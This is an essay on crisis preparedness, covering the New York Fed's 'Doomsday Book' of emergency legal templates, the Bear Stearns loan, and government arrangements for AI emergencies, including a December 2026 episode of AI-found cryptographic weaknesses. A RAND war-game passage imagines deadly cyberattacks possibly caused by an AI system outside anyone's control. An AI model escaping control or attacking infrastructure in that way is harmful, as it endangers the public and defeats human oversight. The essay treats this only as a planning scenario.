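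The FDIC could improvise over that weekend because it had tools for failures it had no time to prepare for. Its bigger staffing problem was in supervision. An internal review of Signature's failure found that, since 2020, on average about 40 per cent of the posts for examining large banks in the New York region had been vacant or filled by temporary staff. Examiners are the most likely to notice a bank is in trouble while there is still time to prepare, so a shortage of them can leave the resolutions staff with days instead of months.

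On the Friday evening, the Bank of England said it intended to put Silicon Valley Bank's British subsidiary into the bank insolvency procedure, which would have protected each customer only up to the £85,000 insurance limit. Many technology firms had far more than that on deposit and needed it to pay their staff. Officials spent the weekend looking for a buyer, and early on Monday the Bank used its powers under the 2009 Act to sell the subsidiary to HSBC for £1. Customers kept access to all their money, without taxpayer support.

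It was an impressive weekend's work, and British officials could hardly have done it under the law they had in 2007. But the subsidiary was small, and one of the world's largest banks was willing to buy it. A few days later, Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to take over Credit Suisse, a much larger international bank, instead of using the resolution plan that regulators in several countries had spent years preparing. The planning had given the Swiss government another option that might have worked, but the government considered a takeover less risky. Regulators still do not know how such a plan would perform with a bank of that size.

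Britain then dealt with a remaining gap more quickly than it had after 2004. If HSBC had not wanted the subsidiary, the Bank of England would have had no easy way to put new capital into a small bank without using public money. A law passed in May 2025 lets it use the deposit compensation scheme for this, and the banking industry pays the cost. Exercises remain part of Britain's preparations. Carolyn Wilkins, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, said in a January 2025 speech that "a plan beats no plan". In *Geopolitics and financial stability*, she recommended testing resolution plans against geopolitical shocks and war-gaming cyberattacks on the whole financial system.

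In 2025 the FDIC again set out to shrink its workforce, this time by about a fifth, as part of the Trump administration's cuts to the civil service. Only two banks failed that year, both small, but few had failed in the years before 2008 either. The agency could again call on former employees in an emergency, since many of those it hired in 2009 and 2010 are still of working age. But a run like the one on Silicon Valley Bank takes a day or two, and even the temporary offices that hired quickly in the last crisis needed six months to do so.

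## The New York Fed's book of emergency powers

Lawyers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York wrote contracts and legal opinions in advance for financial crises that leave no time to recruit, and kept them in a collection they called the Doomsday Book.

The New York Fed is one of the 12 regional banks of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, and carries out most of the Federal Reserve's transactions in financial markets. The Board of Governors in Washington oversees all 12 banks and must approve the most important emergency loans. The president appoints the Board's members, and the Senate confirms them. The New York Fed and the Board have separate legal staffs, which have often disagreed about what the law allows.

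### What the lawyers kept

The book dates from the early 1990s. In June 2022 the New York Fed gave Emre Kuvvet, a finance professor, the introductions to two versions but withheld the documents. According to the New York Fed's *Doomsday Book* (2022), the collection includes draft contracts for emergency loans, for currency swaps with foreign central banks, and for making payments when computer networks fail. It also includes draft public statements, such as a proclamation closing New York's banks for a day, and a resolution for the Board to pass when it approves an emergency loan. The legal opinions in it cover what a reserve bank may do ("can the Bank do it?"), but not whether it should.

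The editor ruled out a "playbook" of general advice because every crisis is different. The book was meant to save lawyers time by giving them a text to modify, and to show them where they had nothing prepared. A copy on disk would still be available if the network failed, though the editor noted that the book still "assumes working computers and printers".

An editor approves every addition and deletion. Kuvvet (2024), in *What Is in the Federal Reserve's Doomsday Book?*, identifies the editor as the bank's general counsel. The revision history gives reasons for many changes. In 1999, for example, the editor removed a memo on lending to a bankrupt company that was not a bank because such a loan seemed implausible, but had restored it by 2004.

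| | Version 4.1, June 2006 | Version 5.0, May 2012 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of the released introduction | 38 pages | 84 pages |
| Contracts | Templates, and past agreements with identifying details removed | Also the actual contracts from most of New York's 2008–09 lending programmes and rescues |
| Notes on the law | Changes to emergency lending powers in 1991 and 2001 | Also the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, with a warning that many of the documents are older |
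| History | A crisis primer for junior officers and a chronology of September 11 | Also a history of the first year of the 2008 crisis, from archives and interviews |
| Readers | Mostly the legal department | Every lawyer at the bank; no longer issued to other staff, who seemed to find it confusing |

### From past crises to war games

Kuvvet quotes an interview in which Thomas Baxter, the bank's general counsel during the 2008 crisis, described how it prepared. Staff recorded what they had done during the 1987 stock market crash, the 1998 near-failure of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, and the days after September 11, when the stock exchange was closed. They then used war games to simulate what they would do in other situations. Baxter does not describe any scenarios or results, so it is hard to judge how demanding the games were.

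The revision history shows more clearly how crises changed the book. The template for emergency loans to non-banks began as a draft in November 1988, and lawyers rewrote it in 1996, in 1999 and again in late 2001. The dollar swap agreement with the Bank of England is dated 14 September 2001, three days after the 11 September attacks. Another draft was meant to support falling asset prices in events like those of 1987 and 1998. A smaller incident, a power cut in August 1990, led to the proclamation closing the banks.

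### The loan to Bear Stearns

Bear Stearns, a large investment bank, funded much of its business with very short-term loans. In the second week of March 2008 its lenders stopped renewing them, and on the evening of Thursday 13 March it warned officials that it would have to file for bankruptcy the next morning.

Because it was not a deposit-taking bank, Bear Stearns could not use the Fed's ordinary loans. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act allowed the Fed to lend to almost any business in "unusual and exigent circumstances", normally with the votes of five governors. Even with permission, the New York Fed would have struggled to lend directly to a firm it did not supervise and had no time to examine. The New York Fed had estimated that it could process only 20 to 30 payments a day for a non-bank without an electronic connection. JPMorgan Chase, a deposit-taking bank, already had that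 connection and handled Bear Stearns's trades and collateral. The lawyers therefore sent the money through JPMorgan on Friday 14 March:

1. The New York Fed lent $12.9 billion to JPMorgan, under an annex to its standard contract for banks.
2. JPMorgan lent the money to Bear Stearns and took securities as collateral.
3. If Bear Stearns did not repay, JPMorgan could hand the collateral to the New York Fed and owe nothing more. The Fed therefore carried the risk, an arrangement known as a non-recourse loan.
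4. JPMorgan would hand over the collateral by using a put option, a right to sell it to the New York Fed in exchange for cancelling the debt. If JPMorgan had simply defaulted, its other lenders might have been entitled to demand their money too.

The loan kept Bear Stearns open until the weekend, when JPMorgan agreed to buy it. On Monday JPMorgan repaid the $12.9 billion with interest, and the Fed began lending directly to other investment banks. The purchase also required the Fed to lend about $29 billion to Maiden Lane, a new company that took over Bear Stearns assets JPMorgan did not want.

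Timothy Geithner, who was president of the New York Fed at the time, wrote in a memoir that the idea of lending through JPMorgan came from Baxter, "taking a page from the Doomsday Book". The book's revision history supports this and shows which pages were useful. A 1999 memo covered lending through another bank, and a 1997 opinion found that reserve banks could make non-recourse loans to banks. In 2004 the editor explained why a default would be unacceptable to most banks and suggested a put option as a possible solution. That year, lawyers also revised the draft Board resolution because the law had changed to let fewer than five governors approve a loan if the others were unavailable. On 14 March 2008, one of the Board's five members was travelling, and the other four approved the loan.

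But New York's lawyers had no finished contract to copy. In 2004 the editor had removed the old template for lending through another bank, partly because it needed so much revision. The lawyers wrote the annex, and in one paragraph they mistakenly called JPMorgan "Bank", their term for the New York Fed. They later corrected the error in the file copy for future users. A memo on the power to make such a loan has the same date as the loan, and fuller opinions on its legality followed in April.

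The book therefore saved the lawyers from working out the structure and its main legal risks overnight, but somebody still had to know the old notes existed. Baxter had helped write the book and had been general counsel since about 1995. He led nearly 50 lawyers, according to a CV published by P.R.I.M.E. Finance (2019). The book was less important to senior decision-makers. Geithner kept a copy in the office and testified in 2014, "We did occasionally go back and consult it".

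### Lehman Brothers and the limits of legal preparation

The Fed had six months after Bear Stearns to prepare for the failure of Lehman Brothers, a larger investment bank. Baxter (2010), in testimony to the official inquiry into the crisis, describes how officials reused earlier solutions. As in 1998, they called the heads of the big banks to the New York Fed, and the banks agreed to finance about $30 billion of Lehman's unwanted assets. Barclays, a British bank, was to buy the rest of Lehman.

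The plan failed on Sunday 14 September. Officials had learned from Bear Stearns that a buyer must guarantee the failing firm's trades until the purchase is complete, but Barclays needed a shareholder vote to do this, and British authorities would not waive the requirement. Baxter told the inquiry that the New York Fed had no legal power to give an unlimited, unsecured guarantee in Barclays' place. On 16 September, the New York Fed agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG, which could pledge its sound insurance businesses as collateral. Baxter was defending decisions he had advised on, but this is at least a case in which the New York Fed's own lawyers found a limit to its powers.

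In *The First Year*, law professor Judge (2016) identifies a different weakness, which is that the Fed concentrated on providing cash in the 13 months between the start of the crisis in August 2007 and Lehman's failure. Judge argues that when a shortage of cash persists despite heavy lending, it usually has a deeper cause, such as doubts about whether firms are solvent. The Fed could have used its control over loans to demand better information. It did send two monitors to each of the four remaining large investment banks after Bear Stearns collapsed, but their only task was to protect the Fed's loans. The Fed needed bank examiners and analysts to assess what a firm's assets were worth, as well as lawyers to advise on whether it could legally lend to the firm.

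### Who checks the lawyers?

Kuvvet objects that unelected lawyers used the book to justify broad powers that Congress had not clearly granted, and that neither Congress nor the public could see them doing it. New York's lawyers generally read the law more generously than the Board's. They relied on a 1995 Supreme Court decision that took a broad view of what national banks may do, but the Board's lawyers did not think the decision applied to the Fed. In Kuvvet's account, the Board was usually more cautious at first but eventually accepted New York's arguments.

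The Bear Stearns loan partly supports this criticism. The 2006 version includes an older memo recording the informal view of the Board's general counsel that reserve banks could not make non-recourse loans. The editor thought this was wrong and pointed readers to the 1997 opinion instead. In 2008 the Fed made a non-recourse loan to support the rescue of Bear Stearns. The New York Fed's lawyers also believed the Board could authorise an emergency loan in advance without telling the public.

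However, the lawyers could not make such a loan themselves. Section 13(3) required the governors to vote for it, and Congress had chosen the vague phrase "unusual and exigent circumstances". Kuvvet's criticism of the secrecy is more convincing. As early as 1994, when Orange County in California went bankrupt, the New York Fed's lawyers considered in a memo whether the Fed could lend to a county, and concluded that it could lend to local governments. Congress had not seen this interpretation, so it could hardly endorse or reject it.

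Getting the opinions released has been difficult. *The New York Federal Reserve's "Doomsday Book" Has Been (Partially) Revealed* (Notes on the Crises, 2024) reports that its author filed more than 120 requests for related records. Officials rejected most of them because the records belonged to the New York Fed, which the Freedom of Information Act does not cover. They refused others, including one for a 1975 memo on emergency lending, citing attorney-client privilege.

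A lawsuit over AIG tested one of the subjects the opinions covered. In return for the 2008 loan, the government took 79.9 per cent of AIG's shares. Starr International, a large shareholder run by AIG's former chief executive, sued in *Starr v. United States* and argued that memos in the Doomsday Book showed the Fed had broken its own rules. In July 2008, two months before the rescue, New York Fed staff had argued in a memo that restrictions on national banks taking shares as part of a loan did not apply to reserve banks. The New York Fed's lawyer told the court that this was the only document, out of tens of thousands, that the bank wanted to keep confidential because of its internal sensitivity.

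In 2015 the trial judge ruled that the Fed had no legal authority to take the shares, but awarded no damages because AIG's shareholders would have lost everything in a bankruptcy. In 2017 an appeals court ruled that the claim belonged to AIG and not to its shareholders, and threw it out without deciding whether taking the shares was legal. The 2012 version of the book still described the extent of this power as uncertain.

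It is still better to prepare such opinions in advance. Without them, lawyers would have to advise on the night a firm is about to fail, when the pressure to find some legal route is greatest. An opinion written in a quieter year gives colleagues time to disagree and leaves a record against which a court can judge what officials did. Confidentiality is easiest to justify for operational weaknesses and advice about particular firms, but the bank could publish its general conclusions about the Fed's powers between crises so that Congress could correct them. South Korea's emergency approval for medical tests, for example, rested on a law published well before Covid-19.

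### How Congress changed the powers

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 banned section 13(3) loans designed to rescue a single company. Emergency programmes now have to be open to a broad group of borrowers, which the Board defined in 2015 as at least five. The treasury secretary must also approve each programme, so a member of the elected president's cabinet shares responsibility for it. The Fed has to disclose its borrowers and their collateral after a delay. The loan to Bear Stearns would now be illegal, but the programme for investment banks that opened the following Monday could still qualify.

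Congress also expanded some powers. It allowed the Fed to lend to important clearing houses, which settle trades between financial firms, and gave the FDIC a process for winding up large financial companies as well as banks. The New York Fed also saw the Act as apparent approval of its earlier, broad interpretation of section 13(3), which included buying assets. Its lawyers relied on a doctrine that when Congress amends a law without changing an official interpretation, it has generally accepted that interpretation. Secrecy weakens this argument, because legislators cannot knowingly accept an interpretation they have not been told about. By 2010 they knew about the main rescues, but not about most of the legal opinions behind them.

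### The same programmes in 2020

When Covid-19 disrupted financial markets in March 2020, the Fed brought back three programmes from 2008 under the same names and a fourth, for money market funds, in a revised form. The table shows when it announced each programme and when lending or purchases began.

| Programme | First time | Delay | In 2020 | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loans to primary dealers, the securities firms that trade with the New York Fed | 16 to 17 March 2008 | 1 day | 17 to 20 March | 3 days |
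| Loans to banks for buying assets from money market funds | 19 to 22 September 2008 | 3 days | 18 to 23 March | 5 days |
| Purchases of companies' short-term debt | 7 to 27 October 2008 | 20 days | 17 March to 14 April | 28 days |
| Loans to investors in securities backed by consumer and business debt | 25 November 2008 to 25 March 2009 | 120 days | 23 March to 25 June | 94 days |

The Fed announced all four programmes within a week in 2020, compared with more than eight months in 2008. But three of the four then took longer to start than they had in 2008. Previous experience seems to have sped up officials' decisions more than the work that followed.

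Preparation was not the only reason officials decided faster in 2020. In 2008 markets failed one after another, so officials could not have announced every programme in March. In 2020 the cause was obvious and affected all markets at once. It was closer to what Judge calls an exogenous shock, such as September 11, for which lending freely is usually the right response. Officials had also seen the damage that followed Lehman's failure, so they had less reason to hesitate.

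Old contracts probably helped most with the purchases of companies' debt and the loans to investors, which needed long agreements with outside firms. The 2012 version of the Doomsday Book contained both sets of contracts, but not those for the money market programme, because the Boston Fed had written them in 2008. Boston also ran the new version of that programme in 2020. Having a template did not guarantee speed. The Fed's Main Street programme for medium-sized businesses had no 2008 model, yet it began buying loans 88 days after the Fed published its terms, which was slightly faster than the revived loans to investors.

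Some of the people who worked on the 2008 response also worked on the one in 2020, though Baxter had left. Lorie Logan, who had worked on the New York Fed's market operations in 2008, was running them by 2020, and the bank again hired the investment firm PIMCO to manage the purchases of companies' debt. The effect of experienced staff is hard to separate from that of the documents, since people like Logan knew both what the contracts contained and what had gone wrong with them.

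The Fed also lent to states and cities in 2020, and Illinois was the first borrower. The New York Fed's lawyers had concluded long before that section 13(3) covered local governments, but the 2006 version of the book had no opinion extending that conclusion to states. In March 2020, Congress publicly supported such lending and provided money to absorb losses, which gave the programme a democratic basis that a confidential opinion could not provide.

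### Yale's crisis archive

The Doomsday Book preserves the experience of the New York Fed's lawyers, mostly for their successors. The Yale Program on Financial Stability, founded in 2013 and led by the economist Andrew Metrick, set out to do something similar for crisis managers everywhere. Its main work since 2017 has been the New Bagehot Project, named after Walter Bagehot, a 19th-century writer whose advice to central banks is still influential.

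The programme's journal publishes case studies of individual crisis measures, so an official designing a bank-debt guarantee can compare several countries' schemes. RePEc's *Research classified by Journal of Economic Literature (JEL) codes* lists studies of Swedish and British guarantee schemes and interviews with Logan and Donald Kohn, the Fed's vice-chairman during the 2008 crisis. Wiggins (2019), in *Lessons Learned*, summarises Baxter's advice on preparing for future crises. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *S&C Financial Services Lawyer Tom Baxter Gives Insights into US Strategy*, Baxter also co-wrote a chapter on the government's legal powers for *First Responders*, a book edited by Geithner, Ben Bernanke (the former Fed chairman) and Henry Paulson (the former treasury secretary).

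Critics can read these publications, as can governments that have never had someone like Baxter. As in memoirs, the people explaining the decisions are often the people who made them, which is a weakness. Interviewees also may not be free to discuss confidential legal advice. The New York Fed's internal history of 2007 and 2008 can draw on more of the bank's records. Kuvvet reports that its intended readers are officials with 10 or 20 years' experience who may want to know why the Fed created its new lending programmes.

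## What governments have prepared for an AI emergency

The New York Fed's lawyers could write down how to make an emergency loan because they had seen several financial crises. Governments preparing for an AI emergency have much less experience to draw on. By December 2026, governments had set up institutes to test AI models and adopted reporting rules for developers, the White House had formed a task force, and China had added AI to its national emergency plan. Few of these arrangements specify who would advise a leader in the first hours of an emergency.

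| Arrangement | Who could advise the decision-maker | Formal role in a crisis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China's National Emergency Response Plan, February 2025 | Officials in the existing emergency system | Yes; the plan lists AI security as a hazard |
| UK AI Security Institute | Its researchers, through the science ministry | None in its founding remit |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Its researchers, through the Commerce Department | A 2025 White House plan wants agencies to consult it about incidents |
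| White House "Super Intelligence Force", October 2026 | Its chair, the director of national intelligence | None among its announced duties |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission's AI Office and a panel of independent scientists | The office receives incident reports, and the panel can send it alerts |

### Emergency plans in China and Australia

China is the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis, according to *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026), an opinion article on the Australian security website The Strategist. The plan treats AI security as a potential national disaster, alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks. Separate national guidelines set out severity levels for AI incidents and a four-phase response, which gives officials agreed terms for describing an incident to their superiors. The article mentions no expert group that would advise China's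 leaders and no exercise of the plan. Britain's 2011 influenza strategy also looked thorough, but it proved inadequate when the country needed it.

Australia decided in December 2025 to handle AI incidents under its general crisis framework, which gives each type of hazard a lead minister. The closest existing type is a cyber incident, defined as an event that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. The cybersecurity minister would lead, and the Department of Home Affairs would coordinate.

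The Strategist objects that many AI emergencies would not fit that definition. If a chatbot coached someone through making a biological weapon, nobody would have broken into a computer, and the minister would need biologists and the chatbot's developer more than network specialists. The developer, often a foreign company, may never have dealt with Australia's emergency officials. Officials would also need to know who can order the developer to restrict a model or switch off a service, and what else would stop working as a result.

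The objection is convincing for the biological case but weaker for an AI system that attacks a power grid, because the cyber team already has the contacts and some practice. Australia could probably keep its cyber arrangements for such attacks and name different advisers for other AI emergencies.

### The White House task force

Donald Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, whose name uses his administration's preferred term for AI, on 4 October 2026. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists four members: Clayton, the chair; Andrew Ferguson, head of the consumer protection and competition regulator; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, which is the kind of access the White House's pandemic experts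 lost in 2018.

None of the four is an AI researcher, so in an emergency they would need technical advice from others. Their announced job was to coordinate federal policy, keep America in the lead, and consult companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. In mid-October, Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force had formally adopted its charter.

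Much of the task force's early work concerned the companies' own controls. In September, leading AI companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the task force met six of them: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that they are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that control standards and board reviews are set for January. The auditors could eventually become useful crisis advisers, since they would know a company's systems without having built them. The government would first need an agreement to consult them and hear what they had found.

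Another arrangement, created by a June 2026 order from President Trump, lets national security agencies see the models with the strongest hacking abilities before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that companies take part voluntarily and that the order gives the government no authority to block a launch. Agencies might learn of a danger weeks before release but would still have to persuade the company to delay it.

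The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect American networks and utilities, has guidance for staff on what senior officials need to know about major risks, national preparedness and the agency's ability to respond (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats*). It addresses a problem similar to one in the Ivy League nuclear exercise of 1982, when nobody had filtered the intelligence reaching the stand-in president. The guidance covers cyber and infrastructure threats in general.

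### The institutes that test models

Britain's AI Security Institute is probably AI's closest equivalent to NEST, the American team of nuclear emergency scientists. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Its researchers test new models for dangerous abilities, often before release, which keeps their knowledge current. But NEST's members have also agreed to deploy in an emergency and know who will call them. The institute's founding remit was to evaluate models, do research and share information, and the government said it was not a regulator. In an emergency, ministers would still meet in COBR, and the chief scientific adviser could invite the institute's staff to SAGE.

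The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. It was also called an AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. The administration's AI Action Plan, published the next month, proposed changing CISA's incident playbooks so that agencies' security chiefs would consult the centre when an incident involved AI. This change would bring the centre's researchers into a response early but would not connect them to the president.

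The British institute started with far more money than the American one. Britain put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became its institute, which had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. Congress allowed the American institute up to $10 million in 2024. The American institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after the change of president.

The NSA, the American agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, also has a Super Intelligence Security Center. The center is part of the section that works with private companies, which gives the NSA contacts that a testing institute might lack.

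### Incident reports in the European Union

The EU relies more on legal duties. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets more exact limits for a first report:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model
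- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

The Act's scientific panel can also alert the AI Office when it suspects that a model poses a risk across the EU. The Commission can then ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that refuse. These powers are stronger than those the American task force has under its voluntary accord.

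The reporting system is less suited to a fast emergency. A report filed two days after a power grid fails would come too late to help officials on the first night, although a company could call earlier. The Act also defines a serious incident by the harm that has occurred, so a developer would probably have nothing to report if its unreleased model found a way to cause harm but nobody had used that method.

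### Exercises for specialists and former officials

In June 2024 CISA held the US government's first tabletop exercise on AI security incidents, at a Microsoft office in Virginia. More than 50 specialists from government agencies and companies spent four hours on a simulated attack involving an AI system. That September, participants in a second exercise, hosted by the company Scale AI in San Francisco, tested a draft playbook on a simulated incident in the financial sector. The final playbook, which CISA published in January 2025, explains how companies can voluntarily share information about AI incidents and what CISA will do with that information.

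CISA turned its exercises into a usable playbook within about seven months, much faster than Britain managed after Exercise Cygnus. But CISA's task was easier, because the participants were the people who would use the playbook, and it required no new law and little money.

RAND, where Thomas Schelling devised his Berlin games, has run AI crisis games in which former and serving officials play the president's senior advisers. It has published findings from some of them, including Robot Insurgency. In that scenario, deadly cyberattacks strike the United States, and players do not know whether a foreign state or an AI system outside anyone's control is responsible. The right response depended heavily on which it was, and RAND recommended building the capacity to analyse and attribute such attacks quickly. NATO's players in Proud Prophet had faced the same problem after the attack on Bonn.

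RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* lists as a common finding of RAND's AI research that governments must develop crisis tools and plans long before a crisis. That conclusion is reasonable, but it didn't take a game to reach it. RAND's games are more useful for showing which missing facts players ask for first. No president took part in RAND's games or CISA's exercises, so neither gave a president practice working with the advisers.

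### A live test in December 2026

The first big public test of these arrangements involved cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords private. Governments were already replacing much of it with post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers, when AI models found weaknesses in some of the older methods. This was at most a borderline AI emergency, since nobody is known to have used the weaknesses in an attack, but officials had to judge an unfamiliar danger and advise the public within days.

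The table draws on a joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI (Anthropic, 2026), *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), and *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Advice or assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Some time in "recent months" | Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, testing unreleased models, separately find weaknesses and promptly tell the US government | None in public |
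| 30 November | Anthropic publishes different research, on the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards | Outside cryptographers see no practical threat |
| 2 December | The NSA reveals that AI companies have disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in use | Operators of the most sensitive US networks should speed up their replacement of it at once |
| 2 December | The NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office issue a joint statement | There is no "immediate and widespread threat" |
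| 3 December | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirms the discovery | It is new and valid, but no immediate threat |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that they made the discoveries | Everyone should follow the NSA's steps |

#### Who heard first

The two companies told the American government first. British officials heard from the NSA, their American partner, through classified channels. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists that questions about who had made the discovery and why its details were secret were "for NSA".

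The British advisers therefore depended on the Americans for information, but the relationship worked. They could confirm the finding a day after the NSA announced it. The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office had adopted the NSA's assessment. A government without such a partner would have had to rely on press releases.

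Some private companies also learned more than the public. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, said, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). He advised people to assume the problem affected both RSA and elliptic curves, the two main families of older public-key methods.

These accounts do not indicate that a law required Anthropic or OpenAI to report. The companies say they consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when. They have not published exact discovery dates, so outsiders cannot work out how long officials had to prepare the 2 December announcement.

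#### Who could check the finding

Anthropic handled its other cryptographic discoveries more openly. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use. According to Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026), Anthropic showed the November research to the US government and the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside cryptographers, before publishing it.

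Some of these results are easier for experts to check than others. A July 2026 blog post, *some notes about anthropics new results*, explains that the HAWK attack was simple to verify because anyone could run the code and see it recover secret keys in a few hours. The AES result, by contrast, only made an existing attack somewhat faster. A computer can check a formal proof of such a result, but experts still have to confirm that the theorem it proves is the one that matters.

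Only people with access to the secret weaknesses could do either. The three American agencies said they made their threat assessment "in consultation with these technology companies". The companies knew the findings best, but they also sell the models that produced those findings and had signed an accord with the same government. Researchers at two rival firms separately found weaknesses, which is some reassurance, though their statement does not say whether these were the same ones. Whitehouse vouched for the discovery but did not explain how British experts had checked it.

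*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects outside experts' attempts to work out the rest from clues. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the methods the NSA wanted operators to remove that 256-bit elliptic curves could be attacked with ordinary computers. The security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a source that researchers had broken one such curve, P-256, but warned that cryptographers use "broken" more loosely than most people do. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the announcements.

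NIST, which sets the civilian standards, might have settled the matter, but the short statement it posted late on 3 December only expressed confidence in the post-quantum standards and named no affected algorithm. Soghoian believes the academics who knew more had promised to keep quiet and risked losing access if they spoke. Secrecy made sense, since even the algorithm's name might have helped an attacker rediscover the weakness. But it also left the public relying on the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust because it breaks codes as well as protecting them.

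Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and kept them secret for its own use, but offers no evidence that it did. The US government has a process for deciding whether to reveal security flaws it finds. Soghoian thinks this process favours secrecy and probably does not cover flaws in the mathematics itself. A president asking how urgent the problem was would want advice from someone with no stake in keeping the old codes breakable.

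#### What the advice was

Matishak and Martin report that the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, and suggested larger versions of established ones, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap where an immediate upgrade was impossible. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, notes that those networks already faced a 1 January deadline for new requirements. A presidential order from June had given federal agencies until 2030 or 2031 to convert their most important systems and until 2035 to finish.

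British and American advice to other organisations differed. NIST told them to accelerate aggressively and promised earlier dates for retiring the old standards. The NCSC kept its existing timetable, under which the highest-priority systems should change by the end of 2030, though Whitehouse said the deadlines "aren't optional". He also said that post-quantum encryption already protected about 70 per cent of British internet traffic. The two countries may have judged the risk differently, or Britain may have thought its timetable was already tight enough.

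The companies' plans are another clue to how seriously they took the findings. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward the conversion of their systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems sooner. Both are obvious targets and have more money and engineers than most organisations, so others might not be able to do the same.

Officials could give useful advice this quickly because they already had a remedy. Cryptographers had spent years developing the post-quantum standards against a different threat, and the mathematics they used happened not to have the newly found weaknesses. South Korea was similarly lucky to have rehearsed for an unknown coronavirus in December 2019. If the models had also found a serious flaw in the new standards, officials would have had far less to recommend.

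#### Confusing announcements

The public explanation went worse than the technical advice. On 2 December the NSA urged immediate action and also joined two other agencies in playing down the threat. The messages were compatible, because one concerned the most sensitive networks and the other the general public, but many people saw only a contradiction. Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician who works on cryptography, said such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare" (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). That night, eight technology companies endorsed the call for faster action.

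Anthropic's research from two days earlier added to the confusion, because readers could not tell whether the NSA meant that work or something else. On the morning of 2 December, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026) had reported British advice to keep to existing timetables. That advice concerned only the published research, but by evening it could easily be mistaken for a reply to the NSA. The next day, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) found no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, and Whitehouse finally made clear that the two discoveries were separate.

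Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies, which depend on cryptography, fell sharply that week. On 5 December the companies and the White House issued coordinated statements, and an American official told Caputo and colleagues, "People don't need to hoard food." Clayton, the task force's chair, also called for the companies and the government to cooperate, which was the task force's most visible part in the episode. Most of the technical advice had come from the NSA and the NCSC, which already had channels to the people who run networks.

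Officials could have avoided some of the confusion with a public statement drafted in advance, like those in the New York Fed's Doomsday Book. A few sentences on whom the advice was for and which discovery it concerned would have been enough. Organisations that panic and replace their encryption in a hurry can knock their own systems offline.

The NCSC expects more such discoveries. Its *Cryptographic agility* (2026) warns that cryptography is developing faster than people are used to. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) argues that frontier models change the risks for every organisation.

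### The loss of the Cyber Safety Review Board

An independent review could establish when the American government learned of the weaknesses, whether it checked them well, and why its announcements were so confusing. The United States used to have a body suited to such work, the Cyber Safety Review Board. Created under a 2021 presidential order, it brought together officials and private experts to investigate major cyber incidents. In 2024 it published a highly critical report on how Chinese hackers had broken into government email accounts run by Microsoft, with recommendations for the company and the government.

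In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board. They were investigating how Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone networks, and they never finished the report. The board could not compel anyone to give evidence, and some of its members worked for companies in the industry it examined, but its published reports gave later officials a record to learn from. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which supported the board, also lost about a third of its staff during 2025.

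## What kept expertise useful and what let it decline

The Cyber Safety Review Board is one of several expert bodies that governments set up after a crisis and later closed or neglected. Other groups lasted and gave good advice when leaders needed it. The table compares nine groups on six factors that might explain the difference. It describes each group around the time a crisis tested it, except for the NEST scientists, who, as far as the public record shows, have never faced a real bomb.

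| Group | Daily use of the skill | Exercises | Who owned the gaps found | Legal authority | Access to leaders | Breadth of scenarios | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
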